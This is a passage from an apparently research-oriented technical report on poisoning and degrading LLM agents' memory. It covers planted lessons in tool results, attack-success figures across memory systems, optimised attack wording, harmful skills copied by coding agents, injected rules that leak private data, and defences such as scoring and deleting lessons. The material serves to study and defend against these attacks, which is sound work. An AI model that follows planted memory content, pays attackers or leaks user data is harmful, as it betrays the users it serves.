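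Task order can affect results as much as chance does. WebArena's default order starts with easy tasks. The agent with no memory passed about 75% of the first ones and less than 40% after the first 150. In that order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent with no memory, a difference within the range of chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points below. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) also found that shuffling changed how well a Dynamic Cheatsheet worked, even though every finished sheet was evaluated on the same coding test.

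If a planted lesson is tested only in the default task order, it might look harmless because the agent had already learned good lessons from easy tasks, or harmful because the hard tasks came just after it. The tester should use several shuffled orders, with the same set of orders in every arm, and plant the lesson early in some runs and late in others.

### The MemoryDojo benchmark

The fullest test of this kind across many sessions is Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), *MemoryDojo*. The benchmark has 155 task sequences covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. Each task is one session. Before a session the memory system retrieves text for the prompt, and afterwards it updates the store:

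c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here x_t is the user's request in session t, M_{t−1} is the store left by the previous session, c_t is the retrieved text, and τ_t is the record of the session, including what the agent read and did. The function ρ is retrieval, and U is everything the system does when it writes to the store, including consolidation. The attacker's only action is to add text to one tool result in one session. A check, ψ(τ_t), equals 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted in session t, such as transferring $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel.

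The results have eleven columns with rather cryptic names:

| Column | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ISR, insertion success rate | Share of runs in which the store contains the planted text, or some version of it, after the session where the agent read it |
| ASR, attack success rate | Share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in that same session |
| RSR, retrieval success rate | Share of all later sessions in which planted content reaches the prompt |
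| PE, PR and PP | Of those sessions, the shares in which the content came only from the original entries, only from later copies, or from both |
| BRT, task-level behavioral reach | Share of all later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted |
| BRT given R | The same share, counting only sessions in which planted content reached the prompt |
| BR, behavioral reach | Share of runs with at least one such later session |
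| TU, task utility | Share of the user's tasks that pass their success checks |
| MU, memory utility | Accuracy on a question about ordinary conversations stored earlier |

PE, PR and PP share a row because they add up to 100%. RSR is calculated over all later sessions, including those in runs where the agent never stored the planted text. BRT is therefore RSR multiplied by BRT given R. Multiplying by ISR as well would count the storage step twice.

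Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. In sequences from a single domain, four of the five stored the planted text in about 98% of runs, but the attack then succeeded at very different rates. With A-MEM, which keeps linked notes on each session, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 21.0% of later sessions. With Graphiti, which turns sessions into a network of facts, it did so in 7.8%. Graphiti can store the planted text word for word and still leave it out of the brief facts it returns.

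The researchers then had a second model search for wording that worked better against each memory system. For Letta, which keeps some core notes permanently in the prompt, this raised BRT from 15.3% to 46.3%. Retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but the agent followed the retrieved text in 64% of sessions, up from 24%. Testing only the first wording can therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Most of these runs began with an empty store, which favors the attacker. In another set, the agent first loaded an average of 48 ordinary conversations into the store. The next table compares both kinds of run on the same mixed-domain tasks. Mem0 stores extracted facts, and Memora stores facts linked to full records of the sessions.

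| Memory system | Planted content retrieved (RSR): empty start, then with history | Attacker's aim carried out (BRT): empty start, then with history | Runs with at least one success (BR): empty start, then with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0%, then 38.0% | 8.2%, then 4.7% | 46.8%, then 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2%, then 5.3% | 2.7%, then 1.5% | 25.0%, then 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7%, then 7.9% | 14.3%, then 0% | 37.9%, then 0% |
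| Mem0 | 38.0%, then 19.4% | 6.4%, then 2.6% | 32.3%, then 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4%, then 44.2% | 8.4%, then 5.3% | 60.5%, then 45.2% |

The ordinary history weakened the attack on every system. For A-MEM and Memora, the agent was about as likely as before to follow planted content once it was in the prompt, so the improvement came from ordinary memories competing with that content during retrieval. Letta went from the most affected system to the only one where the attack had no later successes. The researchers suggest that its existing memories kept the planted text out of the core notes. The remaining risk still matters because a rate of 5% per task adds up over a long sequence. With Memora, the attacker still succeeded at least once in almost half of the runs.

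In the runs with history, poisoning hardly changed the share of user tasks that succeeded, although the average was slightly lower. This doesn't show that poisoning is harmless. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later sessions, so those sessions could not have lowered the success rate much. Most of the attacker's goals also didn't require the user's task to fail. An agent can pay the user's bill correctly and then send $10 to someone else, and an operator who watches only the success rate would miss the second payment.

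Whether task success holds up under a stronger attack is less clear. In the single-domain runs, task success was 11.5 points lower with the improved wording than with the original for A-MEM and 15.8 points lower for Letta, but 8.4 points higher for Memora. The published results for these runs don't include an arm without poison, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the attack. They don't include a filler arm either. MemoryDojo is good at tracing a planted instruction to a visible act, but the four-arm test is needed for a lesson that gives subtly bad advice about ordinary work.

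### When corrupted lessons change nothing

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged what agents had in memory and looked for a change in performance. They tested four memory systems: ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, which serves groups of agents. They emptied full records of past tasks, shuffled their steps or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied lessons, corrupted them or replaced them with irrelevant remarks or meaningless symbols.

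Damaged records usually lowered scores, while damaged lessons mostly made little difference. On ALFWorld, G-Memory with the model Qwen3-235B scored 78.4, but only 47.8 when its reference records came from unrelated tasks. It scored 77.6 with symbols in place of its lessons. ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 on a question-answering benchmark, and between 47 and 56 with changed lessons.

The pattern was similar in ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons, so having full records to copy from does not seem to explain why the other agents ignored their lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but agents given corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless text instead did about as well as those given the real lessons. Some of the benefit seems to come from having any block of text in that place. This is a strong argument for the filler arm, because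 a tester who compared only real lessons with no lessons would credit the whole gain to the lessons' content.

The result doesn't show that planted lessons are harmless. Zhao and colleagues describe their corruption as including reversed causes and altered conditions, but in the example they print, two pieces of sensible advice lose a few words and gain some error markers. A reader can still understand the advice, and presumably a model can too. The advice is also fairly generic. One lesson suggests refining a search that returns the wrong results, which a capable model would probably do without being told. Losing such a lesson does little harm, but a clear instruction to do the wrong thing might do much more.

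Many of the comparisons were also small, with 100 to 134 tasks in each condition. By the approximation above, a comparison with 100 tasks per condition would detect a fall from 70% to 60% only about one time in three. Analyzing the results task by task would improve those odds somewhat. The 30-point falls from damaged records are too large to be chance, but a 10-point effect from damaged lessons could easily have gone unnoticed.

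The same paper has cases where lessons misled the agent. In one, the agent had a shopping lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. When a user asked about the refund on a canceled order, the agent followed the lesson and reported $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened the order details and gave the correct amount, $365.42. The two runs looked at different orders, so the lesson may not fully explain the error, but the agent did cite it when deciding not to look further.

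Other experiments leave little doubt that written rules can do serious damage. Pham and colleagues found that a playbook of readable lessons, which the agent had written itself, lowered AppWorld success by 69.6 points. The OEP attack, which put only general principles into the store, cut GPT-4o's accuracy on grade-school math by more than half. Both sets of rules were coherent and called for a specific action at a step that came up in many tasks.

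A fair test needs a lesson that is readable, plausible and wrong about a step the agent often takes. Garbled text is a poor substitute, and if a vague wrong rule has no effect, that is weak evidence that a precise one would be harmless. If the agent also keeps full records of its tasks, as the agents attacked by MINJA and MemoryGraft did, the tester should plant a false record in a separate arm of the experiment, because an agent that ignores a bad lesson may still copy a bad example.

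## How performance falls after injection

A test with a frozen store measures only the immediate effect of a planted lesson. In real use, the software may save a new record of each task the agent carries out under a wrong lesson, and the agent may read that record in later tasks.

Suppose the agent follows the Venmo lesson and asks a colleague for half of the cable bill. Nobody complains that day, so the software saves the task as a success. When the user wants to split the electricity bill the next month, the agent retrieves the cable-bill record, which looks like separate evidence for the same method. When the model later tidies the store, it merges the two entries into a rule that Venmo shows how the user knows people. The agent then opens Venmo when the user asks it to invite the family to dinner, a task the original lesson didn't cover.

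Experiments have tested each link in this chain, though with different agents and different kinds of memory.

### Agents copy the records they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that save each task with its output and read the most similar past tasks as examples. The first, EHRAgent, is the hospital-records agent that MINJA also attacked. The second, AgentDriver, plans the next few seconds of a self-driving car's path. The third identifies the type of attack in network traffic. All three ran mainly on the small model GPT-4o-mini.

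For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how closely the new request matched the retrieved one, and how closely the agent's output matched the retrieved output. The two similarities rose together, a pattern they call experience-following, which also held for AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Their main plots use running averages, so part of the correlation may come from both similarities rising as the store grew. In some cases, the retrieved request closely matched the new one but the agent's output was quite different from the retrieved output.

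Experience-following is much of the reason that memory helps, since an agent that ignored its records would gain nothing from them, but it also makes wrong records harmful.

To test the effect of bad examples alone, the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's starting records and stopped the agent from saving anything new. Success dropped rapidly within the 500 tasks they ran. Since no new mistakes could enter the records, copying from bad examples was enough to cause the drop.

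These agents copied whole records. A short lesson leaves more for the model to work out. Zhao and colleagues found that damaging an agent's records usually reduced its performance much more than damaging its lessons. Experience-following is therefore probably weaker for lessons, though a lesson that names a specific action, such as opening Venmo, is about as easy to copy as a record.

### A faulty result becomes a precedent

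Copying becomes a bigger problem once the agent saves the copy. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what to save, each starting from the same store:

| What the agent saves | EHRAgent, accuracy | AgentDriver, success | Network agent, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
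| Tasks whose output is correct, or close enough to it | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for the first two agents and made almost no difference for the third. Using a language model as judge helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver still did worse with it than with the original 180 records. Only the check against the correct answer helped all three agents.

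The researchers then looked for errors that spread from one task to the next. They gave AgentDriver the same retrieved examples, but replaced the output in each one with the correct path. The difference in performance between the two versions shows how much the mistakes in the examples hurt the agent. When the agent saved everything, or relied on the model's judgement, the gap widened as the run went on. With the strict check, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct ones.

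Xiong and colleagues attribute the widening gap to error propagation, in which a mistake in one record produces a mistake in the next. That is plausible, but there is another possible cause. As a store grows, retrieval finds closer matches and the agent copies them more faithfully, so the same proportion of bad records could lower performance more later on. Either effect would harm an agent that saves its own unchecked work.

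### Rewriting removes a lesson's conditions

The next step is consolidation, where the model rewrites or merges what it has stored. Dylan Zhang tested this in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, using puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a hidden rule from examples of colored grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 chosen puzzles with no memory. It then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions available and turned them into lessons, rewriting its memory as it went. With those lessons in its prompt, its accuracy on the same puzzles was 54%.

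The study's project page also reports this result as a 54% failure rate, which would put accuracy at 46%. By either figure, the model could no longer solve about half of the puzzles it had solved before. There was no adversary, and every solution it learned from was correct.

Dylan Zhang blames the rewriting. The best evidence is a comparison in which the model wrote lessons from the same records in different orders. The lessons were most useful when the model saw one family of tasks at a time and least useful when records arrived in a continuous stream, as they do for a deployed agent. Scores also fell in longer runs on other benchmarks. In ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments, scores rose for about 20 updates and then declined until the hundredth, ending below the score without memory. On WebShop, the memory system Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 after 8 examples and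 0.20 after 128, the same as with no memory.

Some rewritten entries combined steps from unrelated types of puzzle into a method that solved neither. Others lost the conditions under which they applied. One ScienceWorld entry said that tasks about changing the state of a substance may need a lighter, a fire or an oven, though many of those tasks involve cooling or freezing. In another run, the first version of an entry named an object's size as the property to compare. Fifty rounds later, the entry referred only to some numeric property, so the agent had no guidance on what to measure.

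When the model rewrote its memory across all earlier ScienceWorld tasks, it accumulated about five times as many over-general entries as when it wrote lessons from the current task alone. A language model labeled these entries, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the examples are easy to check by reading them.

If an attacker plants a broad bad rule, such as the one about checking the weather before every booking, consolidation would tend to make it broader. It would tend to drop an exact detail, such as the attacker's account number, because plausible general advice rarely needs one. Yang and colleagues found that the Zombie Agents attack rarely worked on written reflections, which fits this prediction. Consolidation may therefore protect an agent from crude attacks but make it more vulnerable to subtle ones.

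Dylan Zhang recommends keeping the original records and writing general lessons sparingly. In the puzzle tests, an agent that could only keep or delete raw records did as well as one that could also write lessons, and an agent reading only the lessons did no better than one with no memory. Keeping raw records avoids the damage from rewriting, but it doesn't correct records that were wrong to begin with. The clearest of these tests supplied correct solutions. Xiong and colleagues' agents also kept raw records, and those that saved their mistakes went on copying them.

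### Rules learned from noise can outlast it

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, asked what happens when an agent learns under the ordinary mess of office work. They used four kinds of noise:

- irrelevant remarks in the user's request
- extra material among the files, pages or observations that the agent searches
- gaps in the log that the model reads when it writes lessons
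- results attached to the wrong attempt

None of these changed the correct answer or hid the evidence for it. The agent learned from three passes through 50 tasks. The researchers then froze its store and tested the agent on 50 to 80 new tasks, depending on the benchmark.

The study tested three learning methods, including ACE, with two models on six benchmarks. Learning from clean tasks raised the average score by 2.6 to 6.5 points. Learning from noisy ones kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain, depending on the kind of noise, even though the final tests were clean. Damaged logs and mismatched results were about as harmful as clutter in the tasks. A defender who protects the agent's inputs but not its logs could therefore lose much of the benefit of learning.

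The effect was larger for ACE on spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent scored 79.6 with no playbook, 90.0 with one learned from clean workbooks, and 74.2 with one learned from cluttered workbooks. It did worse with the last playbook than with none, even though the clutter was gone during testing.

One failure shows how this can happen. While working with cluttered files, the model had written rules to treat any worksheet the request didn't name as a distraction and leave it alone. Those rules were sensible when the extra sheets were distractions. On a clean workbook, the agent calculated the right value but put it in a spare column because it regarded the main block of data as off limits. The agent had succeeded at the same task with no playbook and with the clean playbook. The software had also used cluttered tasks to choose which version of the playbook to keep, so nothing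 during learning penalized a rule for failing on clean files.

There were 11 tasks in that test that the agent solved both with no playbook and with the clean one, but failed with the playbook learned from clutter. In 7 of them, it cited a rule that the researchers had flagged as shaped by noise. Yu and colleagues rightly call this an association and say that proving causation would require rerunning the tasks without each rule. The counts are weak evidence even for an association. The agent cited one flagged rule on 75 of the 80 test tasks and got 56 of those right, so citing flagged rules seems to have been less common among the 11 failures than elsewhere. In the matching experiment with irrelevant remarks, the agent cited no flagged rule in any of the eight such failures. The spreadsheet case is more convincing because the agent followed the rule.

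Half of that frequently cited rule was a useful precaution, which the agent also learned from clean tasks. Deleting the rule would remove the precaution too.

Mismatched results produced a different error, in which the model explained failures that had not happened. In one case, the agent had completed a task correctly, but the model received the failing result of another attempt. It invented a reason for the failure and used it to justify two new entries. In another run, with 36 of 150 results swapped, the software accepted a round of lessons based partly on such invented failures. The agent later cited one of those lessons on all 50 test tasks.

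More practice did not close the gap between clean and noisy learning. On the spreadsheet benchmark, ACE's score rose from 85.0 after one pass to 90.0 after three with clean learning, but fell from 76.3 to 73.8 under noise. The gap almost doubled, mostly because the clean agent improved. The fall under noise amounts to two tasks out of 80 in a single run. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had a largest deficit of 6.3 points, compared with 15.8 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

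### New items copy old ones

In the last step, the agent uses a wrong item as a pattern for new ones. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EVOMAL* with coding agents that write small programs, called skills, and keep them in a library for later tasks. The attacker only publishes a few skills containing harmful code to a library that the agent uses.

A planted skill can do harm even if the agent never runs it. Before writing a new skill, the agent reads similar ones from the library, and it may copy the planted skill's harmful code into its own version. It saves that version under a name it chose, so a defender who blocks the attacker's skills by name will miss it.

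Across six models and 153 software-repair tasks, agents added a new harmful skill to the library on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many harmful skills as the attacker had planted. These figures are consistent with eight planted skills growing to about 39 with the most resistant model and 72 with the least resistant.

Much of this growth depended on how the attacker presented the code. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate was 41.8% when the attacker surrounded the code with text that encouraged copying and 11.1% without that text. Even without this encouragement, then, the agent sometimes copied harmful code just because it was there. The rate went as high as 86.7% when the attacker wrote the skills' descriptions to match one family of tasks.

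Wu and colleagues also ran the agents for five rounds, removing the planted skills along the way. Three of the six models stayed infected. Qwen3 was the worst: it still added a harmful skill on 68% of tasks in the fifth round, because it was copying from its own earlier copies. An operator who had deleted every entry from the attacker would have wrongly thought the library was clean.

A fixed instruction in the agent's system prompt not to copy this kind of material reduced the rate to at most 6.7% without a significant loss in task completion. The researchers describe it as a soft control that depends on the model, and an attacker who knew about it could probably find another way to encourage copying.

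Code is an extreme case because an agent can copy it exactly. A model usually rephrases a written lesson when it writes a related one, which may remove some of the error each time. These growth figures are therefore better treated as a warning that errors can spread through reuse than as an estimate of how much they would grow in written lessons.

### When contamination spreads

A simple model illustrates when copying can outpace ordinary learning. The model is not a published result, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

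Call an item contaminated if it is the planted one or if the agent produced it by following another contaminated item. Let c be the contaminated share of the store, and suppose it is small. Each task retrieves k items, so the chance that at least one is contaminated is about k·c. When that happens, there is a chance f that the agent follows the item and the record of its own task comes out contaminated too. The software saves contaminated episodes at a rate s_b and clean ones at a rate s_g. Among newly saved items, the contaminated share is then about:

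c_new ≈ k·c·f·s_b / s_g

The store gets worse if c_new is larger than c, which means:

k·f·s_b / s_g > 1

If k = 3 and f = 0.5, then k·f is 1.5, and a filter has to bring s_b/s_g below about 0.67 to stop the contaminated share from growing. A filter that saves 90% of clean episodes does this if it saves 50% of contaminated ones, which makes k·f·s_b/s_g equal to 0.83, but not if it saves 80% of them, which makes it 1.33.

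Even above the threshold, the growth is gradual because each new item is a small part of a growing store. The number of contaminated items grows roughly in proportion to the size of the store raised to the power R, where R is the left side of the condition. The next table follows a store as it grows from 1,000 items, 10 of them contaminated, to 10,000 items, with k = 3 and f = 0.5 throughout.

| Filter | R | Contaminated items at the end | Share at the end |
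|---|---|---|---|
| Saves everything | 1.50 | about 316 | 3.2% |
| Saves 90% of clean and 80% of contaminated episodes | 1.33 | about 215 | 2.2% |
| Saves 90% of clean and 50% of contaminated episodes | 0.83 | about 68 | 0.7% |
| Saves no contaminated episodes | 0 | 10 | 0.1% |

With the third filter, the share of contaminated items falls from 1% to 0.7%, but their number rises almost sevenfold. The agent is less likely to encounter one in later tasks, but cleaning the store requires finding many more.

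Xiong and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how lenient a real filter can be. When a language model judged what to save, EHRAgent's store grew from 100 to 1,881 records over 2,392 tasks, and the agent answered 31.4% of the tasks correctly. Even if the filter saved every correct answer, it must also have saved at least 63% of the wrong ones. EHRAgent retrieves four records at a time, so a planted error that passed this filter as easily as an ordinary mistake would spread if the agent followed and recorded it more than about 40% of the time. The agent was still much more accurate than with a fixed store, presumably because the correct records helped more than the wrong ones hurt, so a planted error could spread even while average accuracy rises.

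The model assumes that the agent retrieves contaminated items in proportion to their number, but an attacker will try to get them retrieved more often. In Srivastava and He's experiment, the agent retrieved planted records roughly five times as often as it would have under proportional retrieval. With that advantage, the filter in the example would have to bring s_b/s_g below about 0.13.

The model also leaves out new mistakes, corrections and deletions. It doesn't suit a playbook, where a single copy of a lesson already reaches every task. What matters there is whether the language model keeps writing reworded versions that remain after the original is deleted.

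### What ordinary sessions do to a planted rule

Planted material may lose its influence as the agent does normal work, even if no one removes it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested this with OpenClaw and Claude Code, both running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A document caused the agent to store a rule that would make it leak private information during a later task, for example by adding the attacker to a calendar event. The agent then spent zero, one, three or five sessions answering questions about harmless documents before it received the task that the rule applied to. The table gives the share of trials in which the leak occurred.

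| Later task | Claude Code: no sessions between, then five | OpenClaw: no sessions between, then five |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 96.7%, then 93.3% | 90.0%, then 86.7% |
| Email | 93.3%, then 86.7% | 36.7%, then 10.0% |
| Shared documents | 83.3%, then 76.7% | 73.3%, then 63.3% |
| Form | 86.7%, then 50.0% | 83.3%, then 66.7% |

All eight figures were lower after five sessions than at the start, and their average fell at every measurement, from 80% to 73%, 70% and 67%. Huang and colleagues conclude that there was no consistent decrease, because some settings went up and down between measurements, but this understates the decline. Each figure seems to come from only 30 trials, so a 3-point change in one setting would be a single trial, but the overall direction is hard to attribute to chance. The planted rules were weakening, though much too slowly for an operator to wait for them to disappear.

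The test was also short, at five sessions, and the harmless sessions were all question answering. An agent doing real calendar work in those sessions might have stored competing memories about calendars or copied the planted rule into new memories. The researchers measured success on ordinary work only in the session where the agent read the poisoned document, so the results don't show whether its later work suffered.

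Warnings helped more before the agents stored an injected rule than after. The researchers placed a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside documents and to ask before sharing information because of a stored rule. In the calendar tests, the reminder nearly eliminated storage from images and PDFs, but the agents still stored the rule from plain text in 84% of trials on Claude Code and 67% on OpenClaw. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and each agent still leaked information in about 97% of trials.

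### Why later feedback often fails to correct the error

Agents can change their minds during a task, so they might drop a wrong lesson once it conflicts with the facts. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens within a single task. The agents reviewed material such as product descriptions, some of which contained content meant to bias their decisions. After each round of planning, they received new information and could revise their plans.

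The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the biased plans. The second corrected 13% of those that remained, and the third corrected 7% of those still left. About 44% of the biased plans therefore remained uncorrected after all three rounds.

The cases that survive one round are probably harder to correct, which would make later feedback look weaker than it is. To check this, the researchers forced the bias to survive one round and let the rest of the task continue normally. This raised the attack's final success by 29.9 points when done in the first round, 9.0 in the second and 3.8 in the third, so the first round did matter more.

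Part of the explanation is that the agent keeps rereading its own earlier reasoning. The attack succeeded 43.5% of the time when the agent had its full history, but 27.2% of the time when the researchers replaced the parts that supported the bias with neutral text. The attack also succeeded more often when the content arrived before the first plan (43.5%) than when the same content arrived after the third round (29.9%), although the same number of feedback rounds remained in both cases.

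The percentages don't apply directly to stored lessons, which Zang and colleagues did not test. But software usually adds a lesson to the prompt before the agent makes its first plan, and injection at that point did the most damage in their tests. A saved record can also bring biased reasoning from one task into the next.

The agent also needs to see evidence that contradicts the error. The attack succeeded 58.8% of the time when tools returned no such evidence, and 43.5% when the agent searched as usual and read whatever it found. In the second case, the tools could always return contradicting evidence, but real tools may not have any.

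A wrong lesson about where to look can keep an agent from seeing evidence that the lesson is wrong. An agent that searches Venmo for roommates has no reason to open the Phone app, where the contact list would reveal the mistake. More rounds of feedback don't help if each round only shows the agent more Venmo payments. One remedy is to require the agent to check a second source before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a payment request, even when a lesson names only one source.

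### What an operator sees

These mechanisms lead to different patterns over time, and one store can show several of them at once.

| Pattern | What happens to results | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad collapse | Most kinds of task start to fail, often soon after an update | A wrong rule about a step that nearly every task includes, or a rewrite that erases useful lessons | The 69.6-point fall on AppWorld with a self-written playbook |
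| Slow drift | Success declines over many tasks, or improves less than it should | Saved mistakes become examples, or repeated rewriting removes conditions | AgentDriver saving every task, in the study by Xiong and colleagues |
| Flat targeted effect | Average success barely moves, but certain requests go wrong or trigger an extra action | A planted item that retrieval selects only for those requests | MINJA on hospital records |
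| Dilution | The harmful behavior becomes rarer | Ordinary items compete with the planted one for a place in the prompt | Ordinary history in MemoryDojo |

A broad collapse is the easiest to notice and usually the easiest to trace, because there is often a recent update to undo. Slow drift is harder to trace, since a decline may mean that the tasks have become more difficult, as in WebArena's default order. An operator can check by running a second agent with an old, frozen copy of the store on a sample of the same tasks. If both agents decline, the tasks are probably the cause. If only the agent with the current store declines, the cause is more likely something it has saved since the copy was made. The copy must predate the poisoning, or both agents will have the same poisoned entries.

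The second agent won't help much in detecting a targeted effect if the sample rarely includes the affected requests. The operator has to count specific actions instead, such as payments to new accounts or calendar invitations to outsiders.

After dilution, the planted item may still be in the store even if the agent appears cured. It can become the closest match again if the user makes a request that few ordinary memories cover, or if the operator deletes old records to save space.

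## Scoring lessons by the results of later tasks

If an agent collects feedback on how its tasks went, the software can record the outcome each time it retrieves a lesson and delete lessons that repeatedly appear in failed tasks. Nobody has to read the lessons or know where they came from, so this method could in principle catch both planted lessons and honest mistakes.

This record measures a lesson's raw return, the average result of the tasks that used it, but the operator wants to know its marginal effect, which is how much the lesson changed those results. A harmful lesson can have a high raw return if it is used on easy tasks, and a helpful lesson can have a low one if it is used on hard tasks.

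### Deleting records that turn up in failures

The three agents that copied their own saved mistakes, in the study by Xiong and colleagues, also tried a deletion rule. The software deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the average result of those tasks was below a threshold. The five-retrieval minimum protects a record from one or two unlucky tasks. The benefit depended on how the software judged the results:

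| Agent | Check against the correct answer: no deletion, then deletion | Language model as judge: no deletion, then deletion |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 38.9%, then 42.7% | 31.4%, then 32.0% |
| AgentDriver | 50.9%, then 51.8% | 37.0%, then 34.0% |
| Network agent | 63.3%, then 67.7% | 60.7%, then 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents with the strict check, but made two of them worse with a language model as judge. The network agent's store was larger with deletion (1,115 records) than without it (1,083). The judge approved at least 85% of that agent's answers, up from 82%, while the share of correct answers fell by almost 8 percentage points. Presumably the rule kept records that led to answers the judge approved, so the agent gave more wrong answers that the judge accepted.

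Even the results with the strict check are weak evidence that the rule finds wrong records. The check had already kept most wrong outputs out of the store, so most of the deleted records were probably correct. Xiong and colleagues found that the agent had not followed the deleted records closely, even when the requests were similar. Removing poor examples is useful, but planted records are different because they do harm when the agent follows them.

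The threshold is also a problem. For EHRAgent, it was 0.7 with the strict check, although the agent answered only 43% of questions correctly. A record could fall below the threshold just because the agent retrieved it for difficult questions.

### A running score

A plain average gives a result from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. MemRL, a memory system published in 2026, instead keeps a running score Q for each stored item. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyze this kind of score and propose a replacement for MemRL. After each task that retrieved the item, the software applies this update:

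Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the task's result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one result moves the score. MemRL chooses what to retrieve by both score and similarity. In a test that repeated 500 operating-system tasks for ten rounds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 80.8% of them in the last round with MemRL, compared with 64.6% with no memory.

Suppose an operator adds a rule to delete any lesson whose score falls below 0.3. A new lesson starts at Q = 0.5, α is 0.1, and the tasks that use the lesson succeed 20% of the time. After n retrievals, the expected score is:

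Qₙ = 0.2 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.9ⁿ

This gives 0.305 after 10 retrievals and 0.294 after 11, so the software removes the lesson after about 11 retrievals.

Actual scores jump around this curve because each task either succeeds or fails. Five failures in a row would be enough to delete the new lesson, since 0.5 × 0.9⁵ is about 0.295. The jumping never stops, either. If μ is the lesson's raw return, the score's long-run standard deviation is:

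√(α/(2 − α) × μ(1 − μ))

For a lesson whose tasks succeed half the time, the standard deviation is 0.11. The threshold is then less than two standard deviations below the lesson's average score, so a good lesson will fall below it by bad luck if the agent uses the lesson often enough. With α = 0.3, the value in RoMeRL, the standard deviation is 0.21, and two failures in a row would delete a new lesson. A larger α removes bad lessons sooner but also removes more good ones.

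### A harmful lesson with a good score

Now suppose the Venmo lesson applies to errands that the agent would complete 90% of the time without it, and that the lesson lowers this to 70%, causing one errand in five to fail. The lesson's score still rises from its starting value of 0.5 toward 0.7. It would then take nine failures in a row to bring the score below 0.3. With a failure rate of 30%, the chance that any given nine errands all fail is about 1 in 50,000, so in practice the rule never removes the lesson.

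The next table compares it with two other lessons. All the numbers are invented.

| Lesson | Success without it | Success with it | Marginal effect | Where the score settles | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice for hard tasks | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | Removes it |
| Bad advice for easy tasks | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.70 | Keeps it |
| Good advice for very hard tasks | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.20 | Removes it |

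The rule deletes only one of the two bad lessons, although both do the same amount of harm. It also deletes a lesson that quadruples the agent's success on very hard tasks. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would delete the bad advice for easy tasks, but it would also delete every lesson for tasks on which the agent succeeds less than 80% of the time.

The same confusion can make scores look more informative than they are. Yang and colleagues found that memories from successful attempts tended to have higher final scores than memories from failures, with a correlation of 0.49 for MemRL and 0.67 for RoMeRL. They take this as a sign that the scores rank memories meaningfully, but the agents repeated the same tasks for ten rounds. An agent that succeeds at an easy task in one round will probably succeed at it again in later rounds, so some correlation would appear even if the memories had no effect.

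### Why more results do not correct the score

RoMeRL's analysis separates what the score measures from what the operator needs. For a given lesson, it uses these quantities:

- μ, the raw return, is the expected result of tasks for which retrieval selects the lesson.
- v₁ is the expected result if someone forces the lesson into the prompt, over a fixed mix of tasks and with the rest of the retrieved text unchanged.
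- v₀ is the expected result over the same tasks if someone forces the lesson out. This is the no-lesson baseline.
- θ = v₁ − v₀ is the marginal effect.
- a = μ − v₁ is the attribution bias, the part of the raw return that comes from when and with what the software retrieves the lesson.

It follows that:

μ − θ = v₀ + a

So the raw return differs from the marginal effect by the baseline plus the attribution bias. Now let Q̂ be the plain average of n results, and σ² the variance of a single result. If the results are independent, the expected squared error of Q̂ as an estimate of the marginal effect is:

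E[(Q̂ − θ)²] = (v₀ + a)² + σ²/n

Only the last term shrinks as results accumulate. For the bad advice on easy tasks, v₀ is 0.9, a is 0 and σ² is 0.21. The squared error is 0.81 + 0.021 after 10 retrievals and 0.81 + 0.0002 after 1,000. The operator then knows very precisely that tasks using this lesson succeed 70% of the time, but still doesn't know that they would succeed 90% of the time without it.

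Estimating even the raw return takes a lot of data when the store is large. By a formula in the paper, about 610 retrievals per item would be enough to give 95% confidence that the estimated raw returns of 5,000 items are all within 0.1 of their true values. If each task retrieved five items, that would take 610,000 tasks. Fewer might be enough, but no amount of data would make the raw return a measure of an item's marginal effect.

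### The memory-reward trap

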